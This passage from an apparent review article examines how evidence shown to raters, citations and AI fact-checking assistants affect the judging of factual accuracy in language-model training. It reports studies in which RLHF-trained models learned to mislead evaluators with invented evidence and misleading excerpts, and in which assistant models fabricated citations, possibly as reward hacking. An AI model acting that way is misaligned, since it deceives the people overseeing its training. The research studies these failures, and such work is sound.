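The researchers also selected their raters, recruiting people in the UK with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. They gave the first 100 recruits 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the 85% agreement required to join the pool. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who provided all the human ratings used in training. About three-quarters of the first group failed, which suggests that judging whether evidence supports an answer is harder than it looks, even when the evidence is on screen and no research is needed.

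The reward model learned from 33,242 pairs. About 27,400 were human comparisons, most of them on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. The other 5,817 came from FEVER, a dataset of claims that human labellers had already checked against Wikipedia. The researchers converted these into pairs automatically, for instance by matching an answer and its proper quote with the same answer and some random sentences. About a sixth of the pairs therefore came from existing fact-checks rather than from GopherCite's raters.

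The reward model received the question, the claim, the page title and the quote, but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the rater. This kept it from relying on details that no rater saw, but it also meant that neither the model nor the rater could detect when the next paragraph contradicted the quote.

### Gains with the search step unchanged

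The main evaluation used 115 questions from Natural Questions, none of which overlapped with the training data, and 121 from ELI5, the Reddit dataset that OpenAI had used for WebGPT. The ELI5 set included only questions whose best human answer had a link. The table gives the share of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
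|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

All four versions used the same search engine and sent it the same queries. The first two rows give the strictest comparison because each model had a single attempt. Reinforcement learning improved the result by 12 questions on each dataset. The intervals overlap, so neither gain is convincing alone, but two gains of the same size on different kinds of questions are unlikely to be luck.

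Selecting the best of many answers had a much larger effect, but some of that effect comes from better pages. When GopherCite draws 64 answers, it works through the search results and bases each answer on a single page, so the reward model chooses between pages as well as answers. On Natural Questions, restricting the supervised model to Wikipedia improved its first answers to 58.3% but lowered its best-of-64 answers to 74.8%. Selection added 30 percentage points when the model could use the whole web and 16 when it was restricted to Wikipedia, as one would expect if the reward model was often rejecting bad pages.

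The highest scores come close to the human standard. Raters judged the dataset's own answers supported and plausible 83.5% of the time when these were paired with Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by human annotators. The highest scores are probably slightly inflated, since Menick and colleagues used 64 samples on one dataset and 16 on the other because those sample sizes had given the best scores.

These results show that feedback from raters who can see quotes produces answers that such raters approve of. The ELI5 evaluation used people who had not rated any training data, so the model had learned more than the preferences of 113 individuals. But the criteria were the same as in training, and every version of the model learned from raters who could see the evidence. DeepMind's interface displayed the claim and the quote in separate boxes, and hiding the quote from some raters would have shown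 how much the quotes contributed.

Some of the improvement may have been possible without raters. On ELI5, the researchers also gave the original Gopher a few examples and search results, then used a word-matching formula to pair its answers with similar passages. This version scored 42.1%, higher than the supervised model's first answers, although each of its answers was chosen from eight attempts.

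### Declining to answer

GopherCite was trained to always answer. To let it abstain, the researchers set a minimum reward score and replaced the best answer with "I don't know" whenever it scored lower. Raising the minimum makes the system answer fewer questions.

When GopherCite declined about 30% of questions, the share of its remaining answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5. The reward score worked better for choosing which answers to withhold than the language model's own probability for each answer. So raters' judgments added information about weak answers beyond the model's own confidence.

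If GopherCite answered 100 questions from Natural Questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it declined 30 of them, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, losing 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. Declining is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where declining 30 out of 100 would lose about 11 good answers and avoid 19 bad ones.

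This kind of abstention does not change what the model has learned. Later researchers tried a different method, training a model to decide for itself when to say "I don't know."

### Supported answers that were false

So far "good" has meant supported by a quote. To measure how often supported answers were also true, Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same answers to TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, in two ways. Some raters saw the claim with its quote and used the usual two criteria. Others saw only the claim, next to the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

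| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted, without evidence | Not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, supervised, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Of GopherCite's answers, 59.3% were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% must have been supported and plausible without being truthful. Adding search, quotes and feedback also made the model less truthful than plain Gopher.

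This looks less alarming in the last column, where the two systems gave equal shares of answers that were both truthful and informative. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, such as "I have no comment", and GopherCite gave almost none of these. Still, a user would have received more falsehoods from GopherCite, each with a genuine quotation.

Two of the failures show how this happens. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page stating that the drink's slogan is "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a fireman whose job is to burn outlawed books and the houses that hide them. Raters marked both answers as plausible, supported and untrue.

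In both cases the quote is accurate and closely matches the claim, but the claim leaves out the setting, an advertisement in one case and a novel in the other. The claim drawn from the novel would have been true if it had read "In *Fahrenheit 451*, they burn them."

Menick and colleagues argue that a format requiring a quote encourages such answers. Suppose the model replies that firemen do nothing special to these houses. That is true, but it is common sense, so hardly anyone has written it down. With no suitable passage to copy, the model has to attach an irrelevant one, and the rater marks the answer as unsupported. "Burn them" comes with an excellent quote. If the rater counts that answer as supported, the instructions tell the rater to prefer it over the true one, and the reward model learns the same preference.

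Answering with a verbatim quote works well when someone has already corrected a misconception in writing. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth. The Red Bull case is less clear than Menick and colleagues suggest. Perhaps no page says that the drink doesn't cause wings to grow, but plenty say that it contains caffeine, so GopherCite could have given a true answer and supported it with a quote.

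The raters' comments on their judgments are more important for the rater-limit hypothesis. These comments suggested that the raters knew the claims were not literally true but ticked "supported" anyway, despite instructions not to do so for an answer they knew to be false. In the toy calculation, an error that a rater notices but does not mark has the same effect as one the rater misses, but a better-informed rater would not have helped here. It is uncertain how many of the false answers were like this, since raters may have believed some of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA themselves.

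Menick and colleagues replied that more attention to such cases could shrink the gap. Their training data had not covered slogans and fiction, so their quality checks had not revealed the problem. They suggested using adversarial methods to find more examples, such as having one model write questions designed to make another fail. This would probably work for raters who already recognise the error. When GopherCite answered a question about palm lines by quoting a joke article ("It means you are a heartless pig"), raters rejected the answer on both criteria.

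However, better ratings can't produce a supporting quote where none exists. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which one could support only by listing every president's occupations. They propose letting models argue from common sense, or using debate, where such a claim would stand if an opponent could not find a counterexample. In the announcement, they also suggest that a future model could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of a Red Bull advertisement.

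GopherCite also accepted pages from any source that Google returned. WebGPT's developers had told people to favour reliable sources, and WebGPT gave truthful and informative answers to 54% of TruthfulQA questions. The two systems differ in many other ways, but WebGPT's result makes it hard to blame quotation itself.

### LaMDA, where crowdworkers corrected the answers

Google had published another approach in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a conversational model with 137 billion parameters. To improve its accuracy, the researchers had crowdworkers research its claims and rewrite its replies, then trained the model to imitate the whole process. This method did not require anyone to choose between two answers that might both be wrong.

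When a reply contained a factual claim that went beyond common sense, the crowdworker looked it up with tools that included a search system, a calculator and a translator. The worker edited the reply to match what the search found and added the web address. Google collected about 40,000 turns of conversation this way and used the recorded queries and edits to train LaMDA to draft a reply, search for support and revise the draft before sending it.

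In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA wrote in a draft that she had influenced Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because Miró had already been working for half a century when she had her first solo shows in the early 1970s. Two searches returned nothing to support the claim, and LaMDA replaced it in the final reply with the detail that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, along with a link.

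Google's main measure was groundedness. Among replies that made claims about the world, this is the share whose claims an authoritative source could support. A related measure, informativeness, is the share of all replies that made such supported claims. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any claim. Subtracting informativeness from that gives the share that made an unsupported claim, shown in the last column.

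| Stage of training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30% |
| After training for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 24% |
| After training with search and corrected replies | 73.2% | 62.3% | 23% |

Groundedness surprisingly rose by 10 points at the middle stage, even though crowdworkers labelled replies as sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and the model had no search tool. Perhaps people who judge whether a reply makes sense also reject some false ones, or the training steered the model towards safer claims. Either way, the share of replies with unsupported claims fell more at this stage than at the next, when crowdworkers could look everything up.

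Search and corrected replies mainly led LaMDA to make more supported claims. About 74% of its replies made claims before this stage and 85% afterwards, while the share with unsupported claims hardly changed. Because this last stage changed both the feedback and the model's own access to search, we can't tell which mattered. Thoppilan and colleagues found that crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often in their own conversations when they had the tools, which confirms that people without search struggle to get facts right. They cautioned that grounding a reply in a known source does not guarantee its accuracy.

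### Sparrow, which showed evidence beside its replies

In September 2022, DeepMind extended GopherCite's method to conversation with a system called Sparrow (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Sparrow is built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and can reply directly or search Google first. If it searches, raters see the extract it used, up to about 500 characters, next to the reply.

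For training, raters usually chose between four replies, two with evidence and two without. Before reading the replies, they said whether the system should search. They then judged whether each reply was plausible and whether any evidence it included supported it. These choices trained the preference model to recognize good replies and to judge when evidence is useful. Separate raters tried to make Sparrow break rules, such as the rule against giving financial advice, and their judgments trained a second reward model.

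When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. The figure was 61% for the same underlying model with only a written prompt and an instruction always to search. Most of this difference seems to come from selection. Sparrow generates eight replies and picks the one with the highest reward, and the prompted model reached 71% when it did the same. That leaves 7 points for the rest of Sparrow's training. The 90% intervals are about 3 points on the 78% and 2 points on the 71%.

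Glaese and colleagues also had raters judge GopherCite again on the 121 ELI5 questions. Its best version scored 59%, down from 66.9% in the original evaluation. The interval is wide enough that the drop could be chance, so a difference of a few points between separate studies that measure support means little.

One of Sparrow's tests measured truth directly, unlike the other measures of grounding. Some of the researchers checked each factual claim in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search, using outside sources and ignoring any evidence in the reply. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as true, compared with 44% of the prompted model's, and about 80% of Sparrow's as at least mostly true. But the participants had asked ordinary questions, and Glaese and colleagues noted that anyone trying to make Sparrow say something false would not find it hard. Since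 only Sparrow could search, the 19-point gap again combines the effect of having evidence with the effect of raters having seen it.

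## Raters persuaded by citations and confident answers

DeepMind told its raters to judge whether the evidence supported each answer. Chatbot users get no such instructions and can see links without opening them. If people reward answers for looking well sourced, showing them evidence may do little to discourage false claims, and training on their judgments may even encourage such claims.

### Votes on answers with links

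In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected public votes on chatbots that search the web. For seven weeks from March 2025, visitors to the Chatbot Arena website could ask any question and see answers from two anonymous models side by side, with clickable links. They could then vote for one answer, call a tie or reject both. The researchers released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Users asked for a single fact in only 19% of the questions, and for analysis, recommendations or explanations in most of the rest.

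To estimate what voters rewarded, Miroyan's team used the same formula that links reward scores to raters' choices, with one extra term:

P(voter prefers A to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γz).

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' overall strengths, z is the difference between their answers on a feature such as the number of citations, put on a common scale, and γ is the estimated coefficient. A coefficient of 0 would mean the feature made no difference. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit ahead on that feature and the models are otherwise evenly matched.

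| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Technical sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Blogs and community sites | 0.061 | 52% |
| Social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Citation count had the largest effect for questions that asked for analysis and no significant effect for requests for practical guidance. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Models that search more widely also cite more sources, so voters may have been rewarding thorough research rather than the links themselves.

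The effects of source type are small, even after allowing for the number of citations. The result for Wikipedia has more innocent explanations than a taste for unreliable sources. The researchers read rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and found that its long, general articles often did not address the question, and that it was a poor source for recent events. In one case the voter had asked about sports news and preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

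Votes also had little relation to accuracy on simple facts. The researchers tested ten of the models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. All ten scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. This doesn't show that voters ignored errors, because the models' accuracy barely differed and most of the voters' own questions needed more than one fact. But a developer who used these votes as a reward would mostly be training for qualities other than accuracy on simple facts.

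### Links that did not support the claim

The most important result comes from a smaller sample of about 780 conversations, for which the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the link beside it, and labelled the linked page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then added the number of claims with each label to the formula.

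Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient, and the number of contradicted claims had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that voters do not distinguish between the two kinds of citation. This is probably true of most voters, but the evidence is weaker than the matching coefficients make it seem. An answer with more cited claims of either kind also contains more information, which voters may like in itself. The "irrelevant" label covers several faults, including links that are only loosely related to the claim and claims that go slightly beyond what the page states. A claim with an irrelevant citation can also be true. Contradictions may have been too rare for an effect to be detectable in a sample of this size.

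Voters responded to the text of search-assisted answers as well as to the links. In a separate test, the researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the same model without it. Voters had no significant preference overall, but they favoured the search version on questions that asked for a fact, perhaps because its answers contained more exact dates and figures.

A vote does not show whether the voter opened any links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether participants checked citations. They showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, either relevant or random, and asked how much they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, but they chose whether to check, so some may have done so because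 they already had doubts. The experiment supports the causal reading of the Search Arena result, at least for trust. People may over-rely on an AI assistant's verdict in much the same way.

Experts seem less impressed by the number of citations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar site for scientific questions, where researchers voted on answers that two models had written from the same retrieved papers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for each answer's length, content and variety of sources. They found that increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while increasing the variety of sources by one standard deviation raised it by 1.8 points.

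These voters knew the subject and could open the cited papers, so they may have checked more carefully than the volunteers in Search Arena. But the answers they saw were also based on a curated set of papers, where useless citations were probably less common, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from expertise. WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters followed written rules about support. Search Arena's result suggests the risk of rating without such rules, but it doesn't measure how those raters behaved.

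If a reward favoured the number of citations, a model with search could raise its score by adding useless links, and one without search could do so by inventing references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in 12 versions of open models from different stages of training, using 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the models were trained to be assistants and 56.7% afterwards. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the assistant versions but not in the versions from before that training.

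Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It scored the assistant versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This would be expected if training had rewarded citations that nobody checked. But the models may also have been following an instruction to supply sources, and the study did not vary the reward during training. On whether the reward was responsible, Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven".

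### Training models against judges who check too little

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on imperfect rewards, then measured whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. The models had only 7 billion parameters and were well behind today's, but the experiment is still one of the few to measure how training affects the people who judge the results.

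The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen's team trained it separately against two reward models, one based on earlier human judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, the site that later hosted Search Arena.

The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a human judge. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

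The evaluators took no part in training the models. For the reading task, 35 freelancers saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Reading the whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. For the programming task, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

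Correctness barely changed, but evaluators approved more answers and made more mistakes. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
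| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues summarise the false positive results as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, by which they mean percentage points. On the reading task, evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence. Evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since the freelancers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model and the students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training.

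In this experiment, the share of errors that raters caught fell as the model trained. The toy calculation had treated this share, d, as fixed. With the first reward, evaluators withheld approval from 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. If the same happens in ordinary training, an estimate of d made at the start will be too high by the end.

On the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence and picked out misleading fragments of the passage. WebGPT's developers had feared something similar with references. One evaluator cited an argument's made-up statistics as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the trained models wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

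### A replication with the missing text restored

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could not check whether it was correct. The code also cut the passage short before giving it to the model in training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

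They then gave the full passage to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

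The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentioned it. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but think the setup greatly exaggerated the effect. Their evidence is partial because they did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model.

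The rater-limit hypothesis is about judges who cannot see the source, so that flaw alone would make the experiment more relevant. But the model couldn't see most of the source either, and the replication restored the passage to both at once. WebGPT has the same problem, because search and evidence were introduced together. Giving the full passage to the model but not to the reward model would show how much the judge's lack of access to the source mattered.

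The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which probably affected the results but left most problems intact. In a comparison close to the clean test, Wen's team rewarded the model for passing all of a problem's tests instead of the two easiest. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The main change was how thoroughly the reward checked each program, so this is good evidence that weak checking can misdirect training.

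The same result is less certain for facts. A model can often fix a faulty program by reasoning better, and a stricter reward favors better reasoning. But reasoning cannot supply a fact that a closed-book model never learned, so the model can improve only by abstaining. It could not abstain in either of Wen's tasks, because it always had to choose an answer or write a program.

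## Measured accuracy of raters with and without an AI fact-checking assistant

The toy calculation assumed the share of errors that raters catch. Several experiments have since measured how accurately people judge facts in model answers, and how much an AI fact-checker helps them. In the most detailed one, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), crowdworkers misjudged about a quarter of the sentences they checked, even though they could search the web. Showing them well-chosen quotations made them more accurate, but only until they had more practice.

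### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most automated fact-checkers follow much the same procedure. DeepMind's version checks one sentence at a time:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five short extracts, and the program keeps searching until it has enough to decide.
3. Select the most relevant extracts and quote them word for word, with their addresses.
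4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim, and judge the claim.
5. Rate the sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

Suppose the sentence is "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C." The program splits this into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs. To check the second claim, it has to combine two quotations, one saying that an adult needs 40 mg a day and the other that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg.

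Claims often need rewriting before a search engine can help check them. For example, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is impossible to check until someone replaces "these elements" with "phosphorus and nitrogen." Some fact-checkers have a separate step for this rewriting.

The last step rejects a sentence if any of its claims is rejected. A program that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will therefore reject about 14% of true sentences that contain three claims, assuming its mistakes are independent.

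Jain's team built their checker by training Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples written by skilled human fact-checkers. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as a confidence score, which was a fairly good guide to how often the verdict was right.

### Raters who could already search

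The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They screened the recruits for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and gave them a short tutorial and a quiz.

| Who judged the sentence | Judgments that were correct |
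|---|---|
| One rater, without the AI assistant | 75.1% |
| The majority of about five raters, without the assistant | 80.6% |
| The AI fact-checker | 87.7% |

The study's appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the AI fact-checker.

Unassisted raters were instructed to research each sentence online, so lack of access to a search engine didn't cause their errors. They may have lacked time, skill or patience. They completed about 25 ratings an hour, and 2.4 minutes isn't long to find and read sources for a sentence with several claims. The rater-limit hypothesis therefore needs to distinguish permission to search from the ability to settle a question by searching. Letting raters use Google may do little for training if they still get a quarter of the sentences wrong.

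These accuracy figures don't directly give the catch rate d. If 80% of the sentences were true, a rater who approved everything would score 80% and catch no errors. Raters also received no credit for choosing "Can't confidently assess", so the scoring penalised caution.

Three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority label as the correct answer. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. Any wrong labels that remained would count against a crowdworker or program that had judged the sentence correctly. The crowdworkers' accuracy was not the limit for human raters, since Google could find and train people whose judgments it was willing to treat as the truth. Raters' apparent inability to check facts is therefore partly a result of decisions about whom to hire and how long to let them work.

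### Ten groups, ten displays

The program was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 71.3% for the majority of unassisted raters. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant less accurate than the raters could still help them.

A new round of raters was divided into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unassisted. Another saw the program's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the program had selected. Six groups saw various combinations that included the program's reasoning, verdicts or confidence score. The last group saw a simple debate made up of two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was not.

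Only the display of search results with selected quotations produced a statistically significant improvement in raters' accuracy. The table compares it with no assistance and with a fuller display that also showed the program's reasoning and verdicts.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the program was right | Where the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
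| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an inference from the other figures in its row. The study also gives two accuracy figures for the unassisted group, 69.3% in its main chart and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower figure fits the other two columns better because the program was right on about 60% of these sentences. Quotations therefore probably improved accuracy by six percentage points rather than four.

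The bottom row shows over-reliance, in which raters follow an AI's verdict when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. For every 100 of these sentences, the fuller display added about nine correct judgments where the program was right and lost six or seven where it was wrong. With quotations but no verdict, raters could use what the program had found without adopting its conclusion, and they gained about five correct judgments where it was right and one where it was wrong.

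Search results alone made almost no difference, with accuracy at 68.7%, as would be expected if raters could already run similar searches. The assistant seems to have helped by picking out the relevant sentence, which saved raters from searching many pages for it. Accuracy was lowest with debate, at 64.9%, but the program had not been trained to argue both sides, and the debate display was twice as long as any other.

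The improvement with quotations is somewhat uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine had any real effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as one in five. Every kind of assistance also made raters spend longer on each sentence, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

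In a separate test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were correct. Accuracy among unassisted raters rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. These raters improved more on the sentences the program got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the program's verdicts. Lack of effort therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the errors.

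### Over-reliance in other experiments

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found much the same pattern with ChatGPT. Its 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. With no evidence, they were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation from ChatGPT raised it to 74%. Participants took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages.

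But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, participants were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no evidence and 54% for those who had the passages. Presenting an argument for each side reduced over-reliance but left people no more accurate overall than the passages did. A company paying raters by the hour might prefer the explanations, since they give the same average accuracy as the passages in less than half the time. But the resulting training data would tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, and these errors would not cancel out because they lean in the same direction.

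Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 participants an AI's verdicts on claims, with two source documents that could be opened on the same screen. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, which did not significantly increase how often they accepted wrong verdicts.

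However, everyone in that experiment saw the verdict and a confidence score, including the group without explanations. Participants accepted about 36% of the wrong verdicts overall. The study suggests that explanations do little extra harm when the evidence is easy to read, but it doesn't show that displaying a verdict is harmless, and DeepMind's raters did best when they saw no verdict.

Expertise or a different order of work may also protect people from an AI's mistakes. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark project in which specialists became much more accurate by auditing earlier labels. The specialists first judged scientific claims alone, then saw an AI's verdict and reasons. They switched about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and the AI misled them only about 17% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.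 Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, which could explain part of the difference.

### Sharing the work, and the effect of practice

The DeepMind team also combined the program's verdicts with the raters', using the program's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident and the raters' majority vote on the other 280.

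The program alone was 87.7% accurate. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate with unassisted raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw search results and quotations. The latter combination produced about 69 more correct labels out of 1,918 than the program alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

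The researchers collected the unassisted votes first and later invited everyone from the earlier experiments to take part in an assisted round, so many of the assisted raters may have had more practice.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difference came from practice. In that experiment, individual unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences they were right on 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group with quotations. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. When the researchers combined these raters' votes with the program's verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations.

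Seeing the program's complete output, including its verdicts and confidence score, now lowered raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve. The results also suggest that experience helped these raters as much as the best assistant did. However, the raters who kept returning may have been better at the task to begin with, so the experiment can't separate learning from selection.

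### Fixed and self-directed search results

DeepMind's experiment compares raters who could search with raters who could search and also had help. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on what evidence does for people who would otherwise have none. The experiment randomly assigned 560 people in the United States to one of three groups. One group saw only questions and answers, one also saw the top three Google results for each question, and one had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

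The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For each question, the researchers had language models write a correct answer, a slightly false one and a seriously false one. Each participant rated nine answers, three of each type, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Group | Correct answers | Slightly false answers | Seriously false answers |
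|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants' own searches | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered people's ratings of false answers by similar amounts. Only people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher. The quality of the results does not seem to explain this difference, since about 91% of the results contained a correct answer in both groups. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer.

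The gap in ratings between correct and slightly false answers was 0.32 points without search, 0.62 with fixed search results and 0.74 when people ran their own searches. Evidence roughly doubled how well people distinguished a subtle error from the truth. Every group saw the same answers and was asked the same questions about them, so this result supports the part of the rater-limit hypothesis about how evidence affects raters' judgments. Search results helped here but not at DeepMind because the unassisted raters there were already searching.

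Even so, people with search results rated slightly false answers above the middle of the scale. Most of those results contained the correct answer, so the remaining problem was how closely people read them or how much they thought a small error should matter.

Participants who saw search results also rated the AI system lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the group without them. They may have noticed more errors and held them against the system, which would mean a penalty c above zero in the toy calculation. Nahar and colleagues point out that the extra reading may also have annoyed people.

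### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

If a program judges facts better than crowdworkers do, a developer could replace the raters instead of assisting them. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a strong claim of this kind in March 2024, when they introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, checks whether it is relevant to the question, and uses Google Search to determine whether it is supported.

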